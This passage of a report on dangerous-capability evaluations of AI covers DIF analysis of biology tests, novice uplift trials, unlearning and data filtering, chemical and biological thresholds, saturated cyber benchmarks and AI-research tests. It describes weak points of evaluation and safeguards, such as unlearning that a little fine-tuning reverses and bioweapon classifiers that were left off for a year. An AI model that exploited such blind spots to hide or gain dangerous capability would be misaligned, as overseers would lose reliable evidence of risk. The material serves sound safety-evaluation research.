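If refusal training lowers the odds of success by the same factor on every question, a DIF analysis cannot distinguish it from lower ability. This worst case is realistic for dangerous capability evaluations, because a test made up entirely of hazardous questions could come close to it. Evaluators should therefore take their anchor questions from outside the test, for example from harmless laboratory questions that no model refuses.

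### Hazardous questions and harmless twins

Nobody appears to have published a DIF analysis of a dangerous capability evaluation. The closest is the HarmBench audit, which concerns whether models refuse harmful requests rather than what they can do. Evaluators who want to try the method will have to adapt work on other kinds of test.

The most useful comparison is probably between a hazardous question and a harmless twin, which requires the same method and reasoning but concerns a harmless microbe. Evaluators would first check that the two questions are equally hard for models that refuse nothing. Suppose that in the middle band of the worked example, both groups gave 14 right answers to the harmless twin. The gap of 14 to 9 would then appear only on the hazardous question. If the models with refusal training also gave only 9 right answers to the twin, the cause would be something the two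 questions share, such as a laboratory technique these models know less about.

Twin questions also ease the anchor problem. If both questions discriminate equally well, a mistake about a group's overall ability shifts its results on both by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the difference between them stays the same. But Wallin and Huang point out that a difference within a pair does not show which item functions differently.

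A deficit on the hazardous twin is likely to arise because the model refuses to answer or because its developer removed the relevant knowledge, for instance by filtering the training data. Evaluators can distinguish these causes by repeating the test on a version without safeguards. If the gap closes, the model had the knowledge; otherwise the knowledge is probably missing, so someone who stole the model would not get it.

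An advantage on the hazardous twin suggests that the question leaked or that the model has a specific ability. New questions on the same hazardous topic would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The harmless twin also has to look harmless. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One of these, OR-Bench-Hard, gives higher scores to models that answer innocent requests resembling harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A harmless twin full of alarming words would therefore provoke refusals too, and the gap between the twins would understate the effect of refusal.

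Models may rarely refuse questions on some tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four models on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. One model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the evaluators saw no refusals from the other three. Refusals therefore cannot explain the gap between the best and worst biology scores, which were 86.4% and 78.1%. Multiple-choice questions may provoke fewer refusals than requests for written instructions, so this result may not apply to other formats.

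### Reasoning models, rival developers and newer models

Evaluators can best compare reasoning and non-reasoning models by running one model in both modes, because its stored knowledge stays the same. If reasoning helps mainly on multi-step questions, hazardous or not, the gain comes from a general ability and should appear on other multi-step tests. A gain on hazardous multi-step questions but not on the matched harmless ones would be better evidence of a specific ability. A gain on questions that require only recall would be puzzling, and evaluators should first check for chance, leaks and changes in how often the model refuses.

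Comparing different developers' models might reveal what each company trained on or left out. A company whose models do unusually well on a whole group of virology questions may have trained on more virology papers, while one whose models do unusually badly may have filtered such papers out.

The HarmBench audit compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, matched on total score. On 94 of the 398 items, the difference between the companies passed a cut-off that about 20 items would pass by chance. Only 13 items passed a stricter cut-off, which limits the risk of any false alarm across all the items to 5%. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. When the researchers matched the models separately within each of these types, only one item still stood out. Most of the 13 items were probably flagged because the total score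 combines different behaviours, although the researchers caution that the narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) used far more data, with 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five general benchmarks. Zheng and Yang looked for DIF between five families of open models, including Llama and Qwen. They split the accounts that had published the models into two halves and analysed each half separately. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half. Chance alone would give 20%.

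Some of this DIF is reproducible, but its cause is unknown. Two language models, which were not told which items had DIF, labelled 250 items with stable DIF and 250 similar items without it for ten yes-or-no content features. None of the features reliably separated the two sets. Human specialists might have noticed subtler differences.

Zheng and Yang then rescored the models using only the half of the items with the least DIF. The overall order hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, the new scores reversed 31% to 47% of the closest pairs, which were models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other. Random subsets of the same size typically reversed 11% to 25%. On the fifth benchmark, the low-DIF items reversed no more pairs than random ones did. If biology tests behave the same way, a lead of less than a point is poor evidence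 that one company's model knows more about pathogens than a rival's.

Comparing older with newer models can reveal item drift, a change over time in how hard an item is relative to the others. If a single question becomes easier for models trained after its publication, it has probably leaked into their training data. If a whole topic becomes easier, including unpublished questions, developers may have trained for it or models may have gained a specific ability. Drift can also distort the linked scales described earlier, because leaked items that connect an old test to a new one make newer models look more able than they are.

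A noisy matching score can create false drift. Suppose newer models are on average one unit abler than older ones and the matching score has a reliability of 0.80. A newer model will then be, on average, about 0.2 units abler than an older one with the same score, because the newer model's score is more likely to understate its ability. Many questions will seem to have become slightly easier when none has changed. A longer matching test reduces the problem.

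### How much wording alone can change

Twins are useful only if they are equally hard, and research on translated tests suggests that evaluators should not assume they are. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on two benchmarks in several languages. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions on academic and professional subjects. For each benchmark, they used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and compared the rest with the English originals.

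On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the tested MMLU items functioned differently than in English. The difficulty of the tested items shifted by an average of 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. A logit is a unit of log-odds, so if a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in English, making the problem 1.14 logits harder lowers that chance to 24%. The refusal effect in the worked example was slightly smaller, at 1.04 logits.

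On MMLU, 21% of the tested items functioned differently in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. The share also varied by subject, from 24% in the humanities to 45% in science and mathematics.

The percentages leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose from the same data because they were stable. Counting the anchors as unaffected lowers the averages to about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all MMLU items. The anchors may also have undetected DIF. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may handle Swahili or Telugu better. Still, these were translations of the same question, and two questions about different microbes could easily differ as much. A single pair of twins is therefore weak evidence, and evaluators should use many pairs.

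### When DIF is the signal

Evidence from school tests suggests that removing items with DIF, which is usually why testers look for it, can be a mistake. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 items from American state tests of English and mathematics taken by pupils in grades 3 to 11. They compared eight pairs of groups, such as girls with boys and pupils learning English with those already fluent. They trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text and identified the words that most influenced the predictions.

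Some of the words, such as "a" and "two", looked like noise. Others pointed to a possible flaw, since items containing names such as Karen and Aaron tended to favour White pupils. But many, such as "summarize" and "equation", came from the subjects being tested. Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the DIF reflected minor subtopics that the designers had meant to include. For example, words linked to an advantage for girls tended to appear in writing tasks, and other research has found that girls write better than boys with the same overall score.

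This conclusion depends partly on how the researchers interpreted the word lists. The text explained at most 32% of the variation in DIF, and only 4% for one pair of groups. A word can also predict DIF without causing it. If one group reads stories better, the phrase "read the following story" will predict DIF, but deleting the phrase will not remove the difference.

The same thing can happen on a test with 30 general science questions and 10 virology questions. Suppose one group of models averages 18 right answers in general science and 7 in virology, while another averages 21 and 4. Both groups average 25 in total. The first group leads by 30 percentage points on the average virology question and trails by only 10 on the average science question, so an analysis that matches models on total score is more likely to flag the virology questions. An exam board might delete them, but an evaluator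 worried about biological weapons is looking for models like the first group, which know more virology than their overall scores would suggest.

The choice of matching score determines which kind of DIF an evaluator will find. Matching on general competence reveals whole topics where a group is unusually strong, and these strengths may be specific dangerous abilities. Matching on other questions from the same topic hides that strength and reveals single faulty items, such as those with leaked answers or wrong answer keys. Evaluators need both analyses, and they need specialists to read the flagged questions before anyone removes them.

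### Too few models and too little data

DIF methods were designed for large groups of people. According to Maeda and Lu, an analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers in each group for each item, and their comparison of girls with boys averaged more than 1,300 per group. The HarmBench audit compared a group of 21 models with a group of 11. With groups that small, on an item that half the models pass, the odds ratio would have to reach about 4 to be statistically significant, even if the researchers tested only that item.

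Models from the same developer are also not independent of one another. Suppose each group's 60 models in the worked example came from ten developers, with six models from each developer and no developer in both groups. If answers from the same developer's models still correlated at 0.3 after matching, the standard error of delta would rise from 1.0 to about 1.6. A delta of −2.4 would no longer differ significantly from zero, and the item would drop from class B to class A.

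Small samples also make item properties hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and used the first to pick the 25 HarmBench items that best separated strong models from weak ones. In the second half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 76%. An evaluator with a few dozen models should make similar assumptions and check whether a flagged item stands out again in new models.

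No sample size helps with an item that every model solves. In the Mantel-Haenszel formula, a band with no wrong answers adds zero to both sums, so it provides no information about either group. The HarmBench audit began with four datasets but dropped three because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. DIF can therefore find odd items in a test that still separates models, but it cannot make a saturated test useful.

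Outside researchers usually can't run a DIF analysis, because most companies publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for results on every item, which would let others look for formatting problems and leaked answers. Developers have a good reason to keep hazardous questions secret, but they could still publish a table of which models answered each item correctly, with items identified only by a number and a broad topic. Outsiders could run the analysis on this table, and specialists with access to the questions could then read the few that stood out.

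## Biology: knowledge tests, practical skill and uplift

Specialists can read the virology questions that a DIF analysis flags and judge whether they are sound, but they cannot tell from a model's answers whether anyone could use those answers to make something.

A home baker may know that too much heat kills yeast and work out why yesterday's loaf stayed flat. Planning a morning's baking for forty people is harder, and judging by touch when the dough is ready takes practice. A baking quiz tests only knowledge. To find out whether a chatbot helps people bake, someone would have to give one group of beginners the chatbot and another only cookbooks, then compare their bread.

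Biological risk involves a similar chain, from knowledge through troubleshooting, planning and hands-on skill to uplift. Uplift depends on the model, the person using it, and what that person could have found without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed and breadth.

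### What each test measures

General competence could explain part of the result on every test in this chain:

| Test | What it measures | What general competence could explain |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Picking the right answer to a question related to hazardous knowledge | Wide reading and good exam technique |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting laboratory work, often from pictures | Reading images and weighing each statement carefully |
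| Protocol questions | Understanding and correcting written laboratory instructions | Close reading and arithmetic |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' opinion of the help they got from a model | Clear writing, literature reviews and project planning |
| Text-based uplift trial | People's written answers with and without a model | The model answering on the person's behalf |
| Laboratory uplift trial | What people manage to make with and without a model | Clear explanations of ordinary technique |

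WMDP is the furthest from measuring practical danger. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, and a model can sometimes pick the right one without having the knowledge being tested. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models could exploit shortcuts, such as clues in the answer options, on roughly a third of the biology questions.

The VCT is much harder to guess. Each question has several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for identifying all the true ones. With five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently, will get the whole question right 22% of the time, which is the average score for expert virologists. Someone who judges 90% of the statements correctly will score 59%. A 16-point gain in judging statements thus becomes a 37-point gain in the score, and some of that gain could come from being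 more careful.

Protocol questions vary in how closely they resemble laboratory work. According to *K-Bench* (2026), LAB-Bench tests whether models understand protocols, scientific papers and figures, while a newer benchmark from the software company Benchling takes its tasks from edits that scientists made to published protocols. Those edits represent the problems scientists meet better than LAB-Bench's questions do. But a model still solves them in writing, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would notice that a culture looks unhealthy.

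Some biology tests are largely programming tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity and acknowledges that an agent can complete most of them by writing code, provided it can find and interpret the biological information. A higher score may therefore reflect better programming rather than deeper biological knowledge, but the improvement could still be dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language-model agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own, which gives more people access to specialised design tools.

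### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with only internet access to novices who also had several leading models from 2025. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.5 times as high with models as without.

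Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, the experts 22.2%, and novices without models 5.1%.

This is good evidence that models help novices answer difficult questions, but it comes from fewer people than the total of 57 suggests. Ten participants answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did the programming tasks, typically one each. The largest gap, 77.8% versus 16.7%, came from an ABC-Bench task, so help with programming may explain much of it.

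The gap disappeared on one long virology task. The researchers had given all participants the main scientific paper they needed, and suspect that this removed the work of finding it. If so, much of a model's help on such tasks may come from searching the literature. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals also affected this task, so it is weak evidence either way.

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without safety classifiers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.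 They worked with a harmless virus and had no human guidance. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The results of the two trials look very different:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Effect of models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on text tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
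| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Risk ratio 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| A typical laboratory task, estimated afterwards | – | – | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. The result is therefore compatible with models doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Before the trial, the researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

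Other results suggest that the models gave some help. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the step. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task combines evidence from all the tasks, so it is more informative than the main result, but the researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

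Smaller trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience make bacteria produce a harmless substance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies, including a ten-person laboratory pilot from 2025. The group with AI tended to do better in that pilot, but it was too small to be conclusive.

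In November 2026 the developer Reflection reported a small text-based trial that compared plans novices made using its model Beam with plans made using another model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The sample was too small to rule out uplift, and it included a large outlier. Also, comparing two models can at most show whether one is more helpful than the other.

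### Were the novices or the models the limit?

In the text trial, the novices often seem to have limited the scores. On LAB-Bench, novices with models scored 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the novices relied too little on the models. Humanity's Last Exam was one exception, with novices with models scoring 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%, although a few participants had found questions from that test online.

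The laboratory trial is harder to interpret. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. These results suggest that the novices lacked skill both in the laboratory and in using the models.

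But the models also made serious mistakes. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' inexperience was not the only barrier. Newer models gave more accurate advice.

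The main obstacle therefore probably differed between tasks. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, so neither group was far from succeeding. Assembling DNA required correct information that the models often failed to provide. Newer models can give more accurate advice much more easily than they can make people less clumsy, so the trial's result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

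A future trial could separate the two explanations by giving a third group of novices correct instructions written by an expert. If they still failed, the main barrier would be hands-on skill, and if most succeeded, it would be the quality of the models' advice.

Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience gives against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, though one bomb-maker is weak evidence about virology. The laboratory trial supports both sides. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, and they didn't, but only 6% of participants completed all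 three core tasks in eight weeks.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Uplift trials cannot show whether hazardous knowledge is separate from general competence, because the models they tested all had both. Researchers can test this by removing the hazardous knowledge from a model and checking what else changes.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also tested unlearning, by training a finished model further to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text while changing its processing of ordinary text as little as possible. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. After adjustment for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 52% to 8%. Its score on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The difference between these drops is striking because WMDP scores had risen almost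 in step with general capability across different models.

However, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) showed that training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples recovered most of the knowledge. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, so the unlearning must have hidden the knowledge more than it erased it.

Filtering is more thorough because the model never reads the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also strongly resisted learning the removed material when later trained on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text on biological threats, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand.

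Anthropic reported a smaller effect from filtering in August 2025. Accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed about a third of the knowledge the test could detect. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it is hard to predict how well filtering would work on a leading model.

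These experiments show that developers can separate some hazardous knowledge from general competence, but they do not show the same for skill, which a model may learn from harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. An attacker might supply that information, or a model might find it with a search tool.

Troubleshooting skill is particularly hard to remove. Keeping cells alive and working out why an experiment failed are everyday tasks in medical research, so filtering out all the training data that teaches them would make the model much less useful to biologists. Filtering may still help by making attackers find the missing information themselves. How much it helps depends on whether a lack of that information is what limits them, which a lower WMDP score cannot show.

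### Deciding after the knowledge tests saturate

When models scored below experts on biology tests, developers could use the results to argue that the risk was low. METR (2026) points out that this argument no longer works because models now outperform experts on most of these tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. However, outscoring experts does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

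Laboratory trials are too slow to fill this gap for every release. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR estimates for LAB-Bench. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check how to interpret results from the quicker tests.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

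In the summary of the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic is more cautious in the main text, where it explains that it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes this threshold and that, as a precaution, it treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed.

The automated tests were inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the VCT it scored 0.58, more than twice the experts' average of 0.221. The VCT was of little use for comparing recent models, because an update to the testing software changed which model scored higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, but with the new software Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59.

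For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on human evaluators. Biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model made errors that only someone with expertise would notice, presented overoptimistic plans, and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic concluded that it could not replace rare experts.

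Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were not, yet graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests a model can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge, at least in planning. However, every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much it helped.

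Anthropic has concluded that its recent models, including Mythos 5 and 5.2, fall below the CB-2 threshold, but the evidence has become harder to judge. When it released Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, it called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from its system card, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudges which ideas are new and which details matter.

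OpenAI is also trying tests that depend less on recalling facts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the answers cannot have leaked from published papers, but 21 results are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability.

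### Thin evidence and the case for caution

The case against relying on such judgments is strong. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, so the result depends heavily on whom Anthropic asked. Most of the experts also used an earlier version without safeguards, which Anthropic suspects had worse judgment than the final model, so the tests may have exaggerated the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz also doubts this method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

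The weaknesses are also mostly failures of general competence, because judgment, originality and knowing how far to trust an estimate matter in every science. A future model could overcome these weaknesses through better general training and cross CB-2 without learning more virology, and its WMDP score might not change.

Anthropic's best reply is that a company can take precautions without measuring the danger precisely. It gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than weaker models had, although it judged that neither had reached CB-2. In May 2025 it had also released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, after a text-based trial found that people did 2.53 times as well with the model. The Active Site trial, which also included Opus 4, found no clear benefit in the laboratory, but it could not exclude one about as large as in the text-based trial. Its results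 came out nine months after the model's release, and waiting for them would have left the model less protected until then.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, and The Next Web reported it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Caution also makes legitimate research harder.

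A developer can close a gap like that, or tighten its safeguards after a worrying trial, only while it controls the model. METR's proposal of two trials a year assumes that developers can meaningfully reverse their release decisions. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release.

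## Cybersecurity and AI research: when general competence is itself the danger

Developers can filter virology papers out of a model's training data and lose little else. Hacking ability is much harder to remove, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing a good one. To repair a fault, a programmer reads the code, works out what it does with unexpected input, runs a test to check, and then fixes it. Someone trying to break in takes the same steps, except for the fix.

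AI research overlaps with general competence even more than cybersecurity does. A researcher reads papers, writes code, designs experiments, interprets statistics and decides what to try next. A model that matched a person at all of these tasks could probably do most work that people do at a computer, so the ability being tested is close to general competence by definition.

### What "specific" would mean here

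The part of a hacking score that general competence does not predict would be a poor measure of danger, though an evaluator could use this residual to define a specific hacking ability.

Suppose an operation on a practice network takes 20 steps and a single mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of its attempts, while a successor that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67%. The successor may have gained no security knowledge and only become better at keeping track of long tasks, which would also make it better at bookkeeping. An evaluator who subtracted general competence would subtract nearly the whole rise (the overadjustment described earlier), but the network's owner would still face a model that succeeds more than five times as often.

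In the persuasion experiments, more fluency made little difference once a message was coherent and on topic. But in a long operation, each gain in reliability can raise the success rate by more than the last. Going from 98% to 99% reliability per step would raise the overall success rate from 67% to 82%.

Under a more useful definition, hacking is specific to the extent that a developer can raise or lower it through training while other abilities stay the same. Extra practice could make a model much better at hacking, but removing the skill would probably damage its ability to program.

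Safeguards can allow some uses of a model and block others, even when tests can't separate its dangerous abilities from its general competence. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders need to do, but blocks riskier requests. The company acknowledges that its filters also stop some harmless work.

### How the contest tests ran out

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from four capture-the-flag competitions. In a typical puzzle, the contestant must find the weakness in a small system and recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, so a computer can mark the answer right or wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, given 30 attempts at each of 37 puzzles, solved all 37 at least once.

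That 100% is weak evidence of reliability, because a model with only a 10% chance of success per attempt would have a 96% chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 30 attempts. An attacker searching their own copy of a program for flaws can try as often as they like, but on a company's network a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

The success rate on a single attempt is more informative. It rose from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. Progress sped up on the log-odds scale, because the odds of success grew by a factor of 2.5 with the first gain and 3.5 with the second, although the second gain was smaller in percentage points (14 instead of 19). The next model could gain at most 7 points.

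Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 puzzles across five categories, including some puzzles from Cybench. Anthropic regards the network puzzles, which require a model to work across several connected machines, as key indicators of catastrophic risk. It reports results for only five of these and rates none as hard. Opus 4.6 solved all five, so the most important category had the least room to show further improvement.

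Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests and that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". But CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a description, still has plenty of room to measure improvement. Opus 4.6 succeeded 66% of the time. Testing by Anthropic's own staff supports the conclusion better, because it revealed abilities that the benchmarks had not captured, although the model also failed many of the hardest tasks.

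In April 2026 Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company thought the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, though two models can tie on a saturated benchmark even when one is much better.

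By September, Anthropic was reporting results for Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OSS-Fuzz is also the name of a Google service for finding bugs in open-source software, and Firefox 147 is also the name of a version of the browser. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, so the new set still showed differences between some strong models.

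### Contest puzzles and flaws in real software

Unlike a contestant, who knows that a puzzle has a solution, someone examining a real program doesn't know whether it contains a serious flaw and may have to search millions of lines of code.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 for a week, during which the model attempted hundreds of challenges alone and helped specialists with real tasks. The testing uncovered several previously unknown flaws in open-source and closed-source software. Finding a new flaw is better evidence of the ability being tested than solving a puzzle, because it is an example of that ability and the model can't have memorised the answer.

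But testers can't tell from a list of discoveries what share of the flaws a model found. A model that finds ten new flaws may have missed a thousand others or none. The number also depends on which programs the testers chose, how much the specialists contributed and how long they all searched. The Center's analyses used tens of millions of tokens, and some sessions lasted several days. Testers might have found more flaws with the same model if they had doubled that effort.

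Counts of new flaws are also a poor way to track models' progress over time. If models find the easiest flaws in a popular program and its maintainers fix them, the remaining flaws will be harder to find. A steady number of discoveries per month could then mean that the models are improving.

Evaluators can measure the share of flaws a model finds by testing it on an old version of a program with, say, 50 known flaws. However, maintainers often publish descriptions of flaws after repairing them, and those descriptions may be in a later model's training data. Mythos 5.1's training data extends to June 2026, so a test that uses flaws published before then could reward the model for recalling them.

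| Evidence | How evaluators judge success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contest puzzles | The model recovers the hidden text | Large programs, and doubt about whether a flaw exists |
| Known flaws in real software | The model finds or reproduces a flaw on a list | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| New flaws in real software | Specialists confirm the flaw | What the model missed |
| Practice networks | The model reaches a set goal across several machines | Often, defenders who notice and respond |

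None of this evidence covers a whole operation. An attacker who knows of a flaw still needs a target that uses the faulty software, and may have to get past other protections, stay unnoticed for weeks and change plans when defenders react. A model that is excellent at finding flaws could still be poor at these other steps. To test this, evaluators would have to run exercises lasting weeks on networks with active defenders, and compare what attackers achieve with the model to what the same attackers achieve without it.

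### Research tasks with checkable answers

Anthropic's tests of AI research became too easy for its models at about the same time as Cybench did. In one task, a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. The pass mark was a fourfold speed-up, which Anthropic estimates would take a person four to eight hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speed-up. In another task, it made a piece of low-level code 190 times as fast with Anthropic's usual scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, so whether the model reached that mark depended on the scaffold.

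Anthropic therefore relied on the staff survey mentioned at the start of this report, in which none of the 16 employees thought, in the end, that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first answered that it already could, or probably could within three months with better tools. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reports no similar follow-up with the 11 who had answered no, and questioning only the people who said yes can only lower the count.

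In its May 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 risk report, METR judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it based that conclusion on later evidence, including its own tests.

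METR's tests show that later models are better at solving problems than at judging which problems matter. On an unpublished machine-learning task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test what the model found. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

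METR also estimated that Mythos Preview could complete half of the software tasks that take people at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the plausible range was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

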